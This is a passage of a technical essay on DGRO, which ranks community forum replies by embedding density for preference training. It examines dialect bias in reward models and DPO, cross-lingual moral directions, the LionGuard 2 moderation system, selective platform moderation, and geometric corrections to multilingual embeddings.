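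With EmbeddingGemma's limit of 0.08 for real tweets, the average penalty in this forum could be at most about 0.06. The middle row is possible only if matched texts have an average similarity of 0.90 or lower, and the bottom row only if it is 0.70 or lower. At Llama-2's figure for German, 0.783, the middle row would be possible but not the bottom one.

How often a penalty changes which reply ranks higher depends on how much the scores vary for other reasons. Suppose incidental differences in wording add noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 to the difference between two scores. If two replies are equally good, the one in the standard variety would then score higher 66% of the time with a penalty of 0.06, 70% with 0.08 and 95% with 0.24.

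The search for similar posts can reduce or reverse the penalty. A post in dialect may retrieve other dialect posts, which members may have answered in dialect. If 90 of the 150 accepted replies were in dialect, the dialect candidate would lead by 0.02 in the middle row.

Unstandardised spelling works the other way, as it does for mixed messages, by making dialect replies less similar to one another.

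### Dialect bias in reward models and preference training

Reward models trained on human preferences also have dialect biases, so a community may not avoid these problems by using one. The evidence about the direction of these biases is mixed.

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. They converted the prompts and answers into African American English, using rules that speakers had checked. Every model then ranked the preferred answer first less often, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17. One model had scored a refusal to give out a partner's phone PIN above an answer that revealed it, but after the conversion it scored the revealing answer higher.

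The models also gave standard answers higher scores than converted versions of the same answers. Even when the prompt was in African American English, all 17 scored a standard answer higher than one in the user's variety. Training a chatbot with these scores would push it towards standard English even with users who write in dialect.

That bias may partly be a reaction to unnatural text. Speakers had rated the spelling rules at only 3.0 out of 5 for naturalness, and the program applied them to answers that mostly came from chatbots. On 2,365 pairs of human-written texts, the bias largely disappeared. Six models significantly preferred standard English, nine significantly preferred African American English and two showed no significant preference. But these texts had no prompts, so they differed from what a reward model normally scores.

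Yang varied the dialect of the question and kept the answer fixed. Eight of ten reward models scored the same correct answer differently depending on the dialect. On average, answers to algorithm problems scored higher when the question was in Standard English, while answers to logic and planning problems scored higher when it was in African American English. All the effects were small.

Single tokens found only in the dialect texts scored higher than those found only in the standard ones, the opposite of what a simple bias against dialect would predict. But the two groups included words as different as "lil" and "Calculate", so their meanings may explain the difference. A community would learn little about how a reward model scores whole replies by checking it on isolated words.

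The problem also arises with DPO, which doesn't use a reward model. *Answering in the User's Variety* (Kou, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined ten open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. After training, the models answered almost everyone in standard American English. The study also measured how much each DPO update favoured replies that matched the user's variety, adjusting for how likely each reply was beforehand. All ten updates favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching African American English and Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore.

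Prestige is one possible explanation, but British spelling also changes only a few letters, whereas African American English differs in grammar. Dialect was also rare in the training data. Fewer than 1% of prompts in the two preference collections that Kou and colleagues checked contained recognisable dialect.

They also added pairs in which the preferred reply was in dialect. In a small model, adding 20,000 such pairs (14% of the training data) had no detectable effect on the features they held back for testing. With 60,000 pairs (33%), the model matched its users more closely, but it also began to use dialect with people who wrote standard English. In one of the four runs, its Singlish replies used the dialect features it had been trained on about nine times as often as the user did.

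Pairs that also penalised excessive or unwanted dialect worked better in that model, though they still missed three of the five targets set in advance. They had little effect in a larger model.

These results suggest that fair density scores might not be enough. In a forum with 10% dialect, roughly 10% of DGRO's pairs would come from dialect posts. Even if DGRO labelled all of them correctly, that might be too few for DPO to learn when to reply in dialect. However, DGRO trains on one community's posts, so its threshold could be quite different.

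### Majority style and norms about form

One could reasonably object that none of this is an error, because a model that writes like the majority is working as intended. DGRO learns what a community does, and if nine in ten accepted replies are in the standard variety, then that is how the community writes. Gerard and Volkova present density as a description of practice, not as a claim about which norms a model should learn.

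The objection confuses a difference in how many members write in each variety with a norm about form. A community has a norm about form if the variety a reply is in affects how readily members would accept it. If few members happen to write in dialect and the rest don't mind, the community has only the difference in numbers.

Two invented forums show why a density score can't tell these apart.

| Forum | Standard replies: written, kept | Dialect replies: written, kept | Share of kept replies in dialect |
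|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerant | 900, 810 | 100, 90 | 10% |
| Strict | 900, 810 | 300, 90 | 10% |

The tolerant forum keeps 90% of replies in both varieties, while the strict one keeps 90% of standard replies and only 30% of dialect ones. DGRO uses only the kept replies, so if their embeddings are alike, it gives a dialect candidate the same score in both forums. Deletion records could reveal the difference if the replies being compared say similar things. Otherwise, dialect replies might have a lower acceptance rate because newer members wrote them or because they covered less popular subjects.

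As with two languages, the separation comes largely from the encoder rather than the members, so the same forum could have a penalty of 0.24 with one encoder and none with another. But an encoder that ignores dialect would miss a norm that members of the strict forum enforce, so it isn't neutral there either.

DPO can also exaggerate the majority's style instead of reproducing it. If the standard reply wins a share $p$ of comparisons with an equally good dialect reply, the DPO loss is lowest when

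$$s(y_S)-s(y_D)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where $s(y)$ is the change in a reply's log-probability during training, as before, and $y_S$ and $y_D$ are the standard and dialect replies. With $p=0.7$ and $\beta=0.1$, the difference is 8.5, so the standard reply becomes about 5,000 times as likely relative to the dialect one as it was before training. Training usually stops well short of this point. But the loss pushes the model towards almost never writing in dialect, not towards writing in it 10% of the time.

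There are norms about which variety suits a situation, and dialect speakers may share them. Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, asked 104 Black Americans which variety a language model should use in seven situations. Most wanted either mainstream English or the option to switch. Respondents leaned towards mainstream English for email and other formal uses, and were more open to African American English in text messages and casual conversation. Mire and colleagues also cite a study in which African American English speakers rated a chatbot that used their variety as less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

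Members of a forum about job applications, including those who speak a dialect, might therefore have a real preference for standard English, while members of a forum for friends might not. The survey also suggests that people want to choose for themselves, and a single ranking of replies cannot give them that choice.

Rewarding a model for using dialect features is not enough to give communities the dialect replies they want. *DiaLLM* (Painter, Srirag and colleagues, 2026) compared three methods of training models to write Australian, Indian and Northern British English, with a classifier for 135 features of dialect grammar and vocabulary as part of the reward. One method optimised for this reward more aggressively than the others, but human judges, each a native or near-native speaker of the variety, did not rate its output as the most dialectal. That output also contained the fewest recognisable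 dialect markers.

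## Judging norms from embeddings outside English

DGRO needs an encoder whose distances, within each language, separate replies that members welcome from replies they reject. An encoder could treat all languages and dialects alike and still fail to do this. Researchers have looked for this kind of distinction in multilingual embeddings by extracting a direction for right and wrong, and Singapore's government uses embeddings to detect abuse in four languages.

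### A direction for right and wrong

In 2022, Schramowski and colleagues described a direction in an English encoder's embeddings that runs from bad actions to good ones. *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues, 2022) tested the method in Arabic, Czech, German and Chinese as well as English.

The method starts from 64 verbs with good or bad connotations. A program puts each verb into ten question templates, such as "Should I …?", and the encoder embeds the questions. The average of the ten embeddings represents the verb. The first principal component of the 64 averages, $w$, becomes the moral direction, and any text with embedding $x$ then gets the score

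$$m(x)=\frac{w\cdot(x-\mu)}{c}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of the verb vectors, and $c$ rescales the verbs' scores to between −1 (very bad) and 1 (very good).

The method uses no labels apart from the choice of verbs. It doesn't need them because the templates keep almost everything else constant, so the difference between good and bad actions is the largest one left. Forum replies also differ in topic, length and style, and their first principal component would probably follow one of those. The moral difference would then make up only a small part of the distance between replies, so a density score would barely reflect it.

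The table shows how closely the scores correlated with crowdworkers' answers from the original study. "Sentence training" means further training on pairs of sentences in all five languages, without matching any sentence to its translation.

| Encoder | English | Arabic | Czech | German | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R, averaged token vectors | −0.30 | −0.07 | −0.03 | −0.14 | 0.10 |
| XLM-R after sentence training | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
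| One model per language, after sentence training | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| XLM-R trained on translated pairs | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.81 |

The method didn't find a moral direction in plain averages of XLM-R's token vectors. The information may still have been there, because the method captures only the largest difference. After sentence training, the correlation was lowest in Czech and Arabic, which had the least text in XLM-R's corpus of the five languages, though still more than ten times as much as Hausa.

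The scores in all five languages were compared with the same set of crowdworkers' answers, which included no data specifically from Arabic or Czech speakers. The correlation of 0.77 in Arabic is therefore weak evidence that the scores match what Arabic speakers think. When Hämmerl and colleagues scored a moral questionnaire and compared the results with human answers from Germany, the Czech Republic, the United States and China, the patterns didn't match. Some models gave a negative score to the statement that it is better to do good than to do bad.

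After training on translated pairs, scores in any two languages correlated at 0.96 or higher, more than the scores in any language correlated with the crowdworkers' answers. Hämmerl and colleagues conclude that such training more or less removes cultural differences. This loss matters less for DGRO than for a moral direction, because DGRO takes its norms from the accepted replies. It could still cause trouble in a bilingual forum where a blunt refusal is normal in one language but rude in the other, because an encoder that gives both versions the same embedding will count acceptance of one as acceptance of the other.

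Film subtitles revealed more basic errors. The table compares the multilingual model's scores for German sentences with its scores for their English translations and with a German-only model's scores.

| German sentence | Meaning | Multilingual, German | Multilingual, English | German-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pures Gift. | Pure poison. | 0.65 | −0.69 | −0.61 |
| Ich erwürg dich! | I'll strangle you! | 0.90 | −0.62 | −0.41 |
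| Hab jemandem einen Gefallen getan. | I did someone a favour. | −0.41 | 0.73 | 0.39 |

The German word for poison looks like the English "gift", which probably explains its high score. Czech sentences with *vrah*, "murderer", also scored positively, perhaps because the word resembles the Russian for "doctor". If an embedding represents poison as a present, labels can do little to correct it. Hämmerl and colleagues looked only at the sentence pairs with the largest differences, so these examples don't show how common such errors are.

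### What later studies found

More recent work suggests that languages do share some of these directions. In *Same Values, Different Languages?* (2026), researchers learned value directions from Chinese data and added them to a language model's activations. This improved the model's value scores in five other languages too.

Such directions may not be specifically moral. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026), researchers subtracted the average activations for unacceptable statements from those for acceptable ones in 14 models. Adding the resulting direction shifted the models' judgments of moral statements, but also their judgments of other norms and plain descriptions. A score along such a direction could therefore reflect general approval or a pleasant subject. The subtitles fit this reading, since the multilingual model gave "I really miss him"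 a negative score in both English and German.

Studies of chatbots' answers have found larger differences between languages than studies of how models represent text. In *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (2024), each model's questionnaire scores in English differed significantly from those in other languages, which counts against the idea that models simply apply English norms in every language. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) tested 13 models in six languages and found that their moral judgments differed substantially between languages. The reasoning behind those judgments varied less and only partly matched the norms of human communities. So when a model answers differently in two languages, that isn't evidence that it has learned how their speakers differ.

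Labelled examples make it easier to recover moral content from embeddings. In *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation*, Skórski (2026) used a language model to translate about 50,000 English tweets and Reddit posts into Polish. Annotators had already labelled the originals for moral concerns such as fairness and loyalty. Linear classifiers trained on unchanged LaBSE embeddings recognised these concerns almost as well in Polish as in English, with AUROC gaps of 0.01 to 0.02. However, Polish has plenty of training text, and posts written by Poles might be harder to classify than translations. The labels also record only which moral concern a post raises, not whether a community would welcome it.

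### LionGuard 2 and local labels

*LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a moderation system from GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency. The system covers Singlish (English mixed with Chinese, Malay and other local languages), Chinese, Malay and, to a limited extent, Tamil. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large turns each message into a vector, and a small classifier uses the vector to estimate whether the message is unsafe and which of six kinds of harm it contains. Only the classifier is trained, which takes less than two minutes.

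Comments from Singaporean forums make up 78% of the 26,207 training texts. Tan and colleagues compared six language models with six human annotators, had the three best-matching models label the texts, and kept only the texts on which all three agreed. The labelling instructions include rules that an encoder couldn't supply. For example, abuse about someone's sexuality counts as an insult, not hate speech, because sexuality isn't on their list of protected traits for Singapore.

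Local data made a large difference to the classifier's F1, a score from 0 to 100 that is high only if a system catches most unsafe texts and raises few false alarms. The classifier had an average F1 of 45.3 when trained only on public English data and 80.3 when trained only on the forum comments. Adding the English data to the comments raised the average only to 81.5.

Tan and colleagues also trained the same classifier on other encoders. The table gives F1 on RabakBench, a Singaporean safety benchmark, and the average cosine similarity between English sentences and their Tamil translations.

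| Encoder | F1, Singlish | F1, Tamil | English–Tamil similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 88.1 | 66.6 | below 0.64 |
| BGE-M3 | 51.9 | 51.0 | 0.64 |
| Snowflake Arctic Embed 2.0 | 44.6 | 41.7 | 0.74 |
| Cohere Embed 4 | 61.1 | 3.8 | 0.35 |

Arctic Embed places translations closest together but scores well below OpenAI's encoder in both languages. Crowding makes raw similarities hard to compare between encoders, but choosing an encoder by translation similarity would have led to the wrong choice here. The table omits Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B and an older Cohere encoder because the paper reports identical scores for the two in Chinese, Malay and Tamil, probably by mistake. The best choice also depends on the test, since Qwen3 scored 87.2 on the paper's internal test and OpenAI's encoder scored 77.0.

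The Singlish result may be somewhat inflated. The LionGuard team also built RabakBench, introduced in *Lost in Localization* (2025). *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) notes that RabakBench's prompts come from online forums, as most of LionGuard's training text does.

Native speakers wrote 391 difficult cases for a separate test. The scores below are weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores for safe and unsafe texts, weighted by the number of each. The last column shows the score a system would get by flagging every message as unsafe, calculated from those numbers.

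| Language | Safe cases | Unsafe cases | LionGuard 2 | Flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 19 | 98 | 85.0 | 76.4 |
| Malay | 27 | 139 | 81.4 | 76.3 |
| Tamil | 36 | 72 | 41.1 | 53.3 |

LionGuard 2 had the highest Chinese and Malay scores of the six systems tested, even though its training data contained almost no text written wholly in either language. Its lead was clear in Malay, where the next best system scored 73.1. In Tamil, it scored lower than a system that flagged everything would have. Every encoder that Tan and colleagues tried was weak in Tamil.

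A classifier trained on Singlish alone scored 50.9 on RabakBench's Tamil texts, and adding Malay and Tamil machine translations of the training comments lowered the score to 23.1. Tan and colleagues suspect that the translating model softened abuse or missed its context. Skórski got much better results with translations, but used a newer model and a language with more training text, and also tested the classifiers on translations from the same model.

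### Why labels can succeed where density fails

As with dialects, a classifier can detect a small but consistent difference that hardly affects distance. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, one for topic and one for tone, and is not rescaled to length 1. Three accepted replies lie at $(-0.4,0.1)$, $(0,0.1)$ and $(0.4,0.1)$, so they differ in topic but are all civil. The median distance between them gives $\sigma=0.4$.

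| Candidate | Embedding | Density | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insult on a typical topic | (0, −0.1) | 0.65 | −0.1 |
| Civil reply on a less typical topic | (0.5, 0.1) | 0.50 | 0.1 |

DGRO would prefer the insult. A classifier trained on civil and insulting replies would learn to ignore topic and would get the order right.

The accepted replies all have the same tone, so a density score could help detect departures from it by giving more weight to directions in which those replies hardly differ. But 150 replies can vary in at most 149 directions, so in a 768-dimensional embedding, there are at least 619 directions in which they don't vary at all. Most of these have nothing to do with norms, and it is hard to tell which ones do without examples of rejected replies.

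A pilot test on Singlish shows how much information an unchanged encoder can hold. A classifier trained for a minute on OpenAI's embeddings scored 82.9, while LlamaGuard 3, a safety model with 8 billion parameters, scored 82.1 after 16 hours of fine-tuning. Labels aren't always enough, as the low hate-speech scores in African languages showed, and they can also be hard to get. A small forum is unlikely to have 26,000 messages to label, and language models can replace human annotators only where the two agree about local norms.

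### What survives on a platform

DGRO has no labels, so it learns about norms only from the replies that remain. Members partly decide which replies remain, but on a large platform company moderators and automated filters also remove posts, and their mistakes differ between languages.

*Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025), written for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US digital rights organisation, examines moderation in Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili (Swahili), Tamil and Quechua. It draws on a survey of 562 frequent social media users and interviews with users, moderators and company staff. The share of respondents who said a platform had removed or restricted their content was 58% for Tamil, 42% for Quechua, 41% for Maghrebi Arabic and 22% for Kiswahili. These figures come from users' own reports, and some of the removals were surely justified,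 so they don't measure moderation errors.

Removals distort a density score only if they are selective. Let $p(x)$ be how common replies like $x$ are among those that members welcome, and $s(x)$ the chance that the platform leaves such a reply up. The surviving record then has a density proportional to

$$p(x)\,s(x).$$

If the platform removed 20% of all replies at random, $s(x)$ would be constant and no ranking would change on average. But suppose members welcome twice as many political replies as bland ones under some post, and the platform removes 60% of the political replies and 10% of the bland ones. The relative densities of the remaining political and bland replies would be $2\times0.4=0.8$ and $1\times0.9=0.9$, so DGRO would learn to prefer the bland reply.

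Many respondents suspected that kind of selection. Maghrebi Arabic and Quechua speakers most often attributed removals to political reasons, and about two-thirds of the affected Tamil speakers believed the platform wanted to silence their opinion. Users can't see why a platform acted, so their suspicions may be wrong. Users also sometimes report a post as a group to get it removed, either to fight abuse or to silence someone.

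Abuse that moderators miss has the opposite effect. Tamil speakers told Elswah and colleagues that platforms ignored caste-based harassment because policies written in the United States didn't mention caste. Former Quechua moderators said they had left harmful posts up because the Spanish policies had no equivalent for the terms. One user repeatedly reported a harassing post without success, then posted screenshots of the abuse to complain about it. The platform removed the screenshots, leaving only the original abuse in the surviving record.

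Members' votes can partly correct for missed abuse, because a post that stays up doesn't count as accepted unless someone answers or endorses it. But votes can't correct for deleted replies, which are missing from any collection made after the deletions, including the VK posts used to test DGRO.

Users also change how they write to keep their posts from being removed. Some Maghrebi Arabic speakers replace letters with numbers or leave out the dots that distinguish Arabic letters. Some Tamil speakers put spaces or asterisks inside words. If only the disguised version of a word survives moderation, DGRO may rank a normally spelled reply lower and train the model to use the disguised version, even where no filter is in use. LionGuard 2 lost only 1.5 points of F1 on random misspellings in Singlish, but users choose these disguises specifically to defeat automated systems.

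Some Quechua speakers avoid moderation by posting in Quechua what they expect a platform to remove in Spanish. A record of posts in both languages could then make a topic look acceptable in Quechua and unwelcome in Spanish, even though the same speakers welcome it in both.

Communities that share a language can have different rules. TikTok allowed Kenyan creators to post about khat, a stimulant plant, but removed such videos from Tanzania. A pool of Kiswahili posts from both countries would mix the two policies, and the shared language would give an encoder no basis for separating them. JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform with about three million users, relies mainly on human moderators and judges Kiswahili posts by the norms and context of each country. Its moderation record is probably a better guide to local norms, though this approach would be hard to extend to a much larger platform.

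If DGRO ranks replies badly in a particular forum, a few hundred replies labelled by its members could help identify the cause. If a classifier trained on the embeddings of those replies also fails, despite consistent labels, that suggests the encoder doesn't capture the distinction members are making. If the classifier succeeds where density fails, either the embeddings contain the distinction but distance obscures it, or the record is biased. Comparing the members' labels with what the platform kept and removed can help separate these two explanations, if the deleted replies are still available.

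## Correcting the geometry and checking the result

Most corrections for a distorted embedding space work on vectors an encoder has already produced, so a community can apply them without retraining. Others change the encoder or the text it receives. Researchers have mostly tested these corrections on search, translation matching and classification, so any benefit to DGRO is inferred from how the density score works.

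### Subtracting language averages

The simplest correction, centring, subtracts from each embedding the average for its language:

$$x'=x-\mu_L$$

Centring removes the language part of the similarity score. In the earlier search example, an unrelated text in the query's language had a similarity of 0.40 with the query and outranked the query's translation, which had a similarity of 0.35. After centring, only the meaning parts remain. These are 0 for the unrelated text and 0.25 for the translation, so the translation now ranks first.

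Jang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT*, compared centring with a method of their own on four mixed-language pools. They embedded 533,000 English passages and their machine translations, then averaged the differences to get one vector for each language:

$$V_L=\frac1N\sum_i\left(x_i^{L}-x_i^{\text{English}}\right)$$

For English queries, SHIFT subtracts $\alpha V_L$ from the embedding of every document in language $L$ and leaves the queries unchanged. The strength $\alpha$ ranges from 0 to 1. The table gives average nDCG for English queries, both for SHIFT and for a method that removes the strongest direction in each language's embeddings.

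| Encoder | Uncorrected | Centring | One direction removed | SHIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual E5 | 0.633 | 0.721 | 0.722 | 0.737 |
| EmbeddingGemma | 0.758 | 0.762 | 0.764 | 0.765 |
| BGE-M3 | 0.715 | 0.703 | 0.711 | 0.717 |

Of the three models, only multilingual E5, which has the strongest same-language preference, gains much from SHIFT. With Chinese queries on one of the pools, SHIFT raised E5's score from 0.321 to 0.825 and BGE-M3's from 0.824 to 0.831.

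At full strength, SHIFT and centring are almost the same operation. Jang and colleagues computed both from the same translated passages, so $V_L$ equals $\mu_L-\mu_{\text{English}}$, and both methods leave the same straight-line distance between an English query and a document. Their cosines differ because only centring moves the origin to the middle of the data. For BGE-M3, that difference alone turns a small loss into a tiny gain. DGRO's kernel uses straight-line distance, so choosing between SHIFT and centring would affect it only if someone rescaled the corrected vectors to length 1.

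Centring doesn't require many texts from a small language. The expected squared error of an average over $n$ texts is the variance within the language divided by $n$. In the search example that variance is 0.60, so 200 Hausa posts would give an expected squared error of 0.003, while the squared distance between the two language averages is 0.60. The choice of texts matters more than the number. If a forum's Hausa posts are mostly about farming and its English posts about visas, the difference between the averages includes topic, and centring removes that difference too. Using translations of the same texts avoids this problem.

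Centring also can't fix whatever mismatch remains between the embeddings of a text and its translation, and that mismatch may be the bigger problem for low-resource languages. *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?* (2026) reports erasing up to 128 directions from encoders that handle both images and text, and finding no evidence that the encoders' failures depend on the directions that identify a language.

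### Removing directions and whitening

Instead of subtracting a fixed vector, a correction can delete whole directions. If $v_1,\dots,v_r$ are perpendicular directions of length 1, then

$$x'=x-\sum_{j=1}^{r}(v_j\cdot x)\,v_j$$

has no component along any of them. A method called All-but-the-Top subtracts the average of the whole collection and then deletes its first few principal components. When Kim and colleagues applied it to multilingual E5, average nDCG barely moved, from 0.536 to 0.539 on Belebele and from 0.714 to 0.716 on XQuAD, a similar set of translated passages and questions. The Belebele average hides large changes in both directions. Chinese rose from 0.340 to 0.418, while Arabic fell from 0.485 to 0.419.

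Ren, Sun and Liang (2025), in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, deleted only the direction of the overall average embedding. This clearly improved classification in 29 of 38 encoders and clearly harmed it in none, but the gains were small. In a closer comparison of five encoders, it changed scores by −0.05 to +0.69 points.

Whitening goes further and equalises the variance in every direction:

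$$x'=D\,\Lambda^{-1/2}D^{\top}(x-\mu)$$

The columns of $D$ are the principal components and $\Lambda$ holds their variances, so whitening divides each component by its standard deviation. It lowered the scores of all five encoders by 0.6 to 5.2 points. Whitening magnifies the directions with the least variance, whether they carry meaning or noise.

It could do much worse in a small community. Two hundred posts can vary in at most 199 directions, so a 768-dimensional encoder has at least 569 directions in which their variance is zero. Ren and colleagues add $10^{-6}$ to each variance to avoid dividing by zero. They estimated the variances from 100,000 sentences. With 200 posts, the same formula would multiply differences in the zero-variance directions by 1,000, compared with about 18 in a typical direction where the posts do vary, if the total variance is 0.60. A new message that differed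 slightly in a zero-variance direction would then look very far from everything else.

*LEACE* (2023) is a more careful tool, which changes embeddings as little as possible while ensuring that no linear classifier can detect a chosen concept in them. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) used it to erase language from the embeddings of E5-large-instruct. Scores on more than half of 28 translation-matching tasks changed by less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, and none fell by more than 0.01. A few improved greatly, one from 0.283 to 0.500. Small changes are to be expected in this kind of task, because the candidates are usually all in one language and the language signal then gives none of them an advantage.

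### Hubs and separate bandwidths

Cross-domain similarity local scaling (CSLS) targets hubs. It lowers the score of any text that is close to many others:

$$\text{CSLS}(x,y)=2\cos(x,y)-r(x)-r(y)$$

Here $r(x)$ is the average cosine between a query $x$ and its ten nearest stored texts, and $r(y)$ is the average cosine between a stored text $y$ and its ten nearest queries. In the earlier example of a hub, a bland text had a cosine of 0.60 with every other text, while unrelated texts had 0.36 with each other. To outrank the bland text, a relevant text needs a cosine above 0.60 under plain cosine but only about 0.49 under CSLS, because CSLS subtracts each stored text's $r(y)$, which is 0.60 for the bland text.

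Idris and colleagues computed CSLS for African languages, but only to predict transfer between them. It predicted transfer no better than plain nearest-neighbour matching, which is little evidence of how well it corrects a search.

Dividing a candidate's density among the accepted replies by its density among random replies would have a similar effect for DGRO. In the earlier example, the bland reply scored 0.73 among the accepted replies and the specific one scored 0.67. Among random replies, the bland one would still score 0.73, but the specific one would score only 0.61. The ratios would be 1.00 and 1.10, so the specific reply would rank higher.

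Separate bandwidths address a different problem, that texts in one language may lie closer together than texts in another. The kernel becomes

$$K(x,x_j)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x-x_j\|^2}{2\sigma_{LM}^2}\right)$$

where $L$ and $M$ are the languages of the two replies and $\sigma_{LM}$ is the median distance between replies in those languages. The table applies this to the earlier forum in English and Swahili, with $\sigma^2$ at 1.66 for English pairs and 0.82 for Swahili ones.

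| Candidate | Kernel, one bandwidth | Kernel, separate bandwidths |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, in English | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Fairly close, in English | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Irrelevant, in Swahili | 0.78 | 0.61 |

The correction removes the irrelevant Swahili reply's undeserved lead. Cross-language pairs need a third bandwidth, which also compensates for the gap between the two languages' average embeddings.

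A textbook density estimate divides each kernel by $\sigma^d$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. DGRO can omit this divisor because its single bandwidth makes it the same for every candidate. With separate bandwidths the divisors differ, and in 768 dimensions they would favour Swahili pairs over English ones by a factor of more than $10^{117}$. A community using separate bandwidths should therefore omit the divisor and treat the result as an adjusted similarity, not a true density. Separate bandwidths also can't fix a bad ordering within one language, because they rescale all of that language's distances equally.

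### LangSAE Editing

Kim and colleagues' method, LangSAE Editing, uses a sparse autoencoder to look for the language signal in a much larger set of features. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that represents a vector as a combination of a few features from that set, then reconstructs the vector from them.

1. Train the autoencoder on embeddings from one encoder. For multilingual E5, it expands the 1,024 numbers of an embedding into 262,144 features, keeps the 4,096 strongest and sets the rest to zero.
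2. Run texts in each language through it and record how often each feature is active.
3. For each language, select the features that are active in at least 99.9% of its texts. Add any that reach this level in two or more other languages.
4. To edit an embedding, compute its features, set the selected ones to zero, reconstruct the vector and rescale it to length 1.

On mixed-language pools, removing the features raised average nDCG from 0.536 to 0.653 on Belebele and from 0.714 to 0.861 on XQuAD. Reconstructing the vectors without removing any features gave only 0.541 and 0.720, so almost all of the gain comes from the removal. Russian scores barely changed on Belebele but rose from 0.797 to 0.896 on XQuAD. With a different encoder, jina-embeddings-v3, the average rose only from 0.540 to 0.543 on Belebele and from 0.741 to 0.756 on XQuAD.

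Once the autoencoder is trained, editing takes 0.04 milliseconds per text, about an eighteenth of the time needed to embed the text again. Training took about six hours on eight graphics processors and used 96 million passages. Kim and colleagues did not compare their method with per-language centring, so it isn't clear that the added complexity is justified. On Chinese questions, their method doubled multilingual E5's score. Jang and colleagues more than doubled it by subtracting a vector, though their pool contained a different set of languages.

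Removing only the features that are frequent in a single language lowered the Belebele average to 0.518, below the uncorrected score. The gain evidently requires removing the features that several languages share as well, so part of it may come from removing a common offset rather than from hiding which language a text is in.

The threshold in the third step is delicate.

| Threshold | Belebele | XQuAD |
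|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.653 | 0.861 |
| 99.7% | 0.482 | 0.737 |
| 99.5% | 0.087 | 0.204 |

This is a problem for a language with little text. A feature active in 99.5% of texts has a 37% chance of being active in every text in a sample of 200, since $0.995^{200}=0.37$. With only 200 Hausa posts, the method would therefore remove many of the features that the search cannot work without. Kim and colleagues had over two million passages per language for this step.

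LangSAE Editing also needs a language label for each text, as do centring, SHIFT and separate bandwidths. A code-switched message has no single correct label. Suppose its embedding lies halfway between the Hausa and English averages and a program labels it Hausa. Subtracting the Hausa average leaves

$$\tfrac12(m_H+m_E)-m_H=\tfrac12(m_E-m_H).$$

Hausa and English texts now share the same centre, but the mixed message still lies half the original gap away from it. Before the correction it at least lay between the two languages, whereas now it sits apart from both. Subtracting a separate average for mixed messages would help, and so might subtracting a blend of the two language averages, weighted by the share of words in each language. Both depend on where the particular encoder places mixed text.

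### Why raw encoders gain more

In Hämmerl and colleagues' experiments, whitening raised accuracy at matching translations from 50.4% to 70.0% for XLM-R and from 37.5% to 45.1% for mBERT. Accuracy rose only from 85.2% to 87.4% for the multilingual Sentence-BERT, which had already been trained on translated pairs.

XLM-R and mBERT were trained to predict missing words, which doesn't reward useful distances between whole sentences, so a large offset or an outlier dimension can remain in their vectors without hurting the predictions. Removing it reveals information the vectors already contained. In a fine-tuned encoder, contrastive training has already corrected much of this distortion. The remaining high-variance directions are therefore more likely to carry meaning, and flattening them loses some of that meaning.

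Multilingual E5 is also fine-tuned, yet it gains a lot from centring by language, possibly because of the contrastive loss. If every text in a training batch is in the same language, the language signal adds the same amount $c$ to every similarity, which multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{c/\tau}$ and leaves the loss unchanged. Such batches therefore don't push the encoder to shrink the signal. The loss does so when a query's partner is in another language and some of the unrelated texts share the query's language, because the signal then raises the similarity of those texts to the query relative to the partner's.

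### Training the encoder further

Further training can improve the match between a text and its translation, which subtraction can't do. Uemura and colleagues made AfriE5 from mE5-large-instruct by combining two objectives:

$$L=L_{\text{contrastive}}-\frac1B\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\log Q_{ij}$$

$B$ is the number of queries in a batch. $P_{ij}$ is the share of relevance that a reranker assigns to passage $j$ for query $i$, and $Q_{ij}$ is the share implied by the encoder's similarities. The second term trains the encoder to imitate the reranker, which is usually more accurate.

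The training data came from English sentence pairs in which one sentence follows from the other or contradicts it. Uemura and colleagues machine-translated the pairs into nine African languages and used each pair in four combinations, with both sentences in the African language, both in English, or one in each, in either order. Two sentences count as partners if one follows from the other, and as unrelated if they contradict each other. This is promising for a density score, because sentences with opposite opinions are often close together when measured by plain distance.

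Training for one pass over the data on a single graphics processor raised the average score on AfriMTEB-Lite from 62.0 to 63.7. The score for judging whether one sentence follows from another, the task most like the training data, rose from 64.5 to 69.0, and the clustering score rose from 43.9 to 45.7. Scores also improved for languages outside the nine, and the average over the full 59-language benchmark rose from 61.3 to 62.4.

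Translation quality mattered. A strict filter that kept about 60,000 examples gave an average score of 63.2 on a slightly smaller set of tests. A looser filter that kept 433,000 gave 62.5, and the strictest, which kept only 7,500, gave 58.3. Without the combinations that mix languages, the score was 62.3.

Penalising crowding has done less. Meyer and Buys continued to train nine open language models on text in ten African languages, adding the average cosine between tokens to the usual loss:

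$$L=L_{\text{text}}+\lambda\,\frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i\neq j}\cos(h_i,h_j)$$

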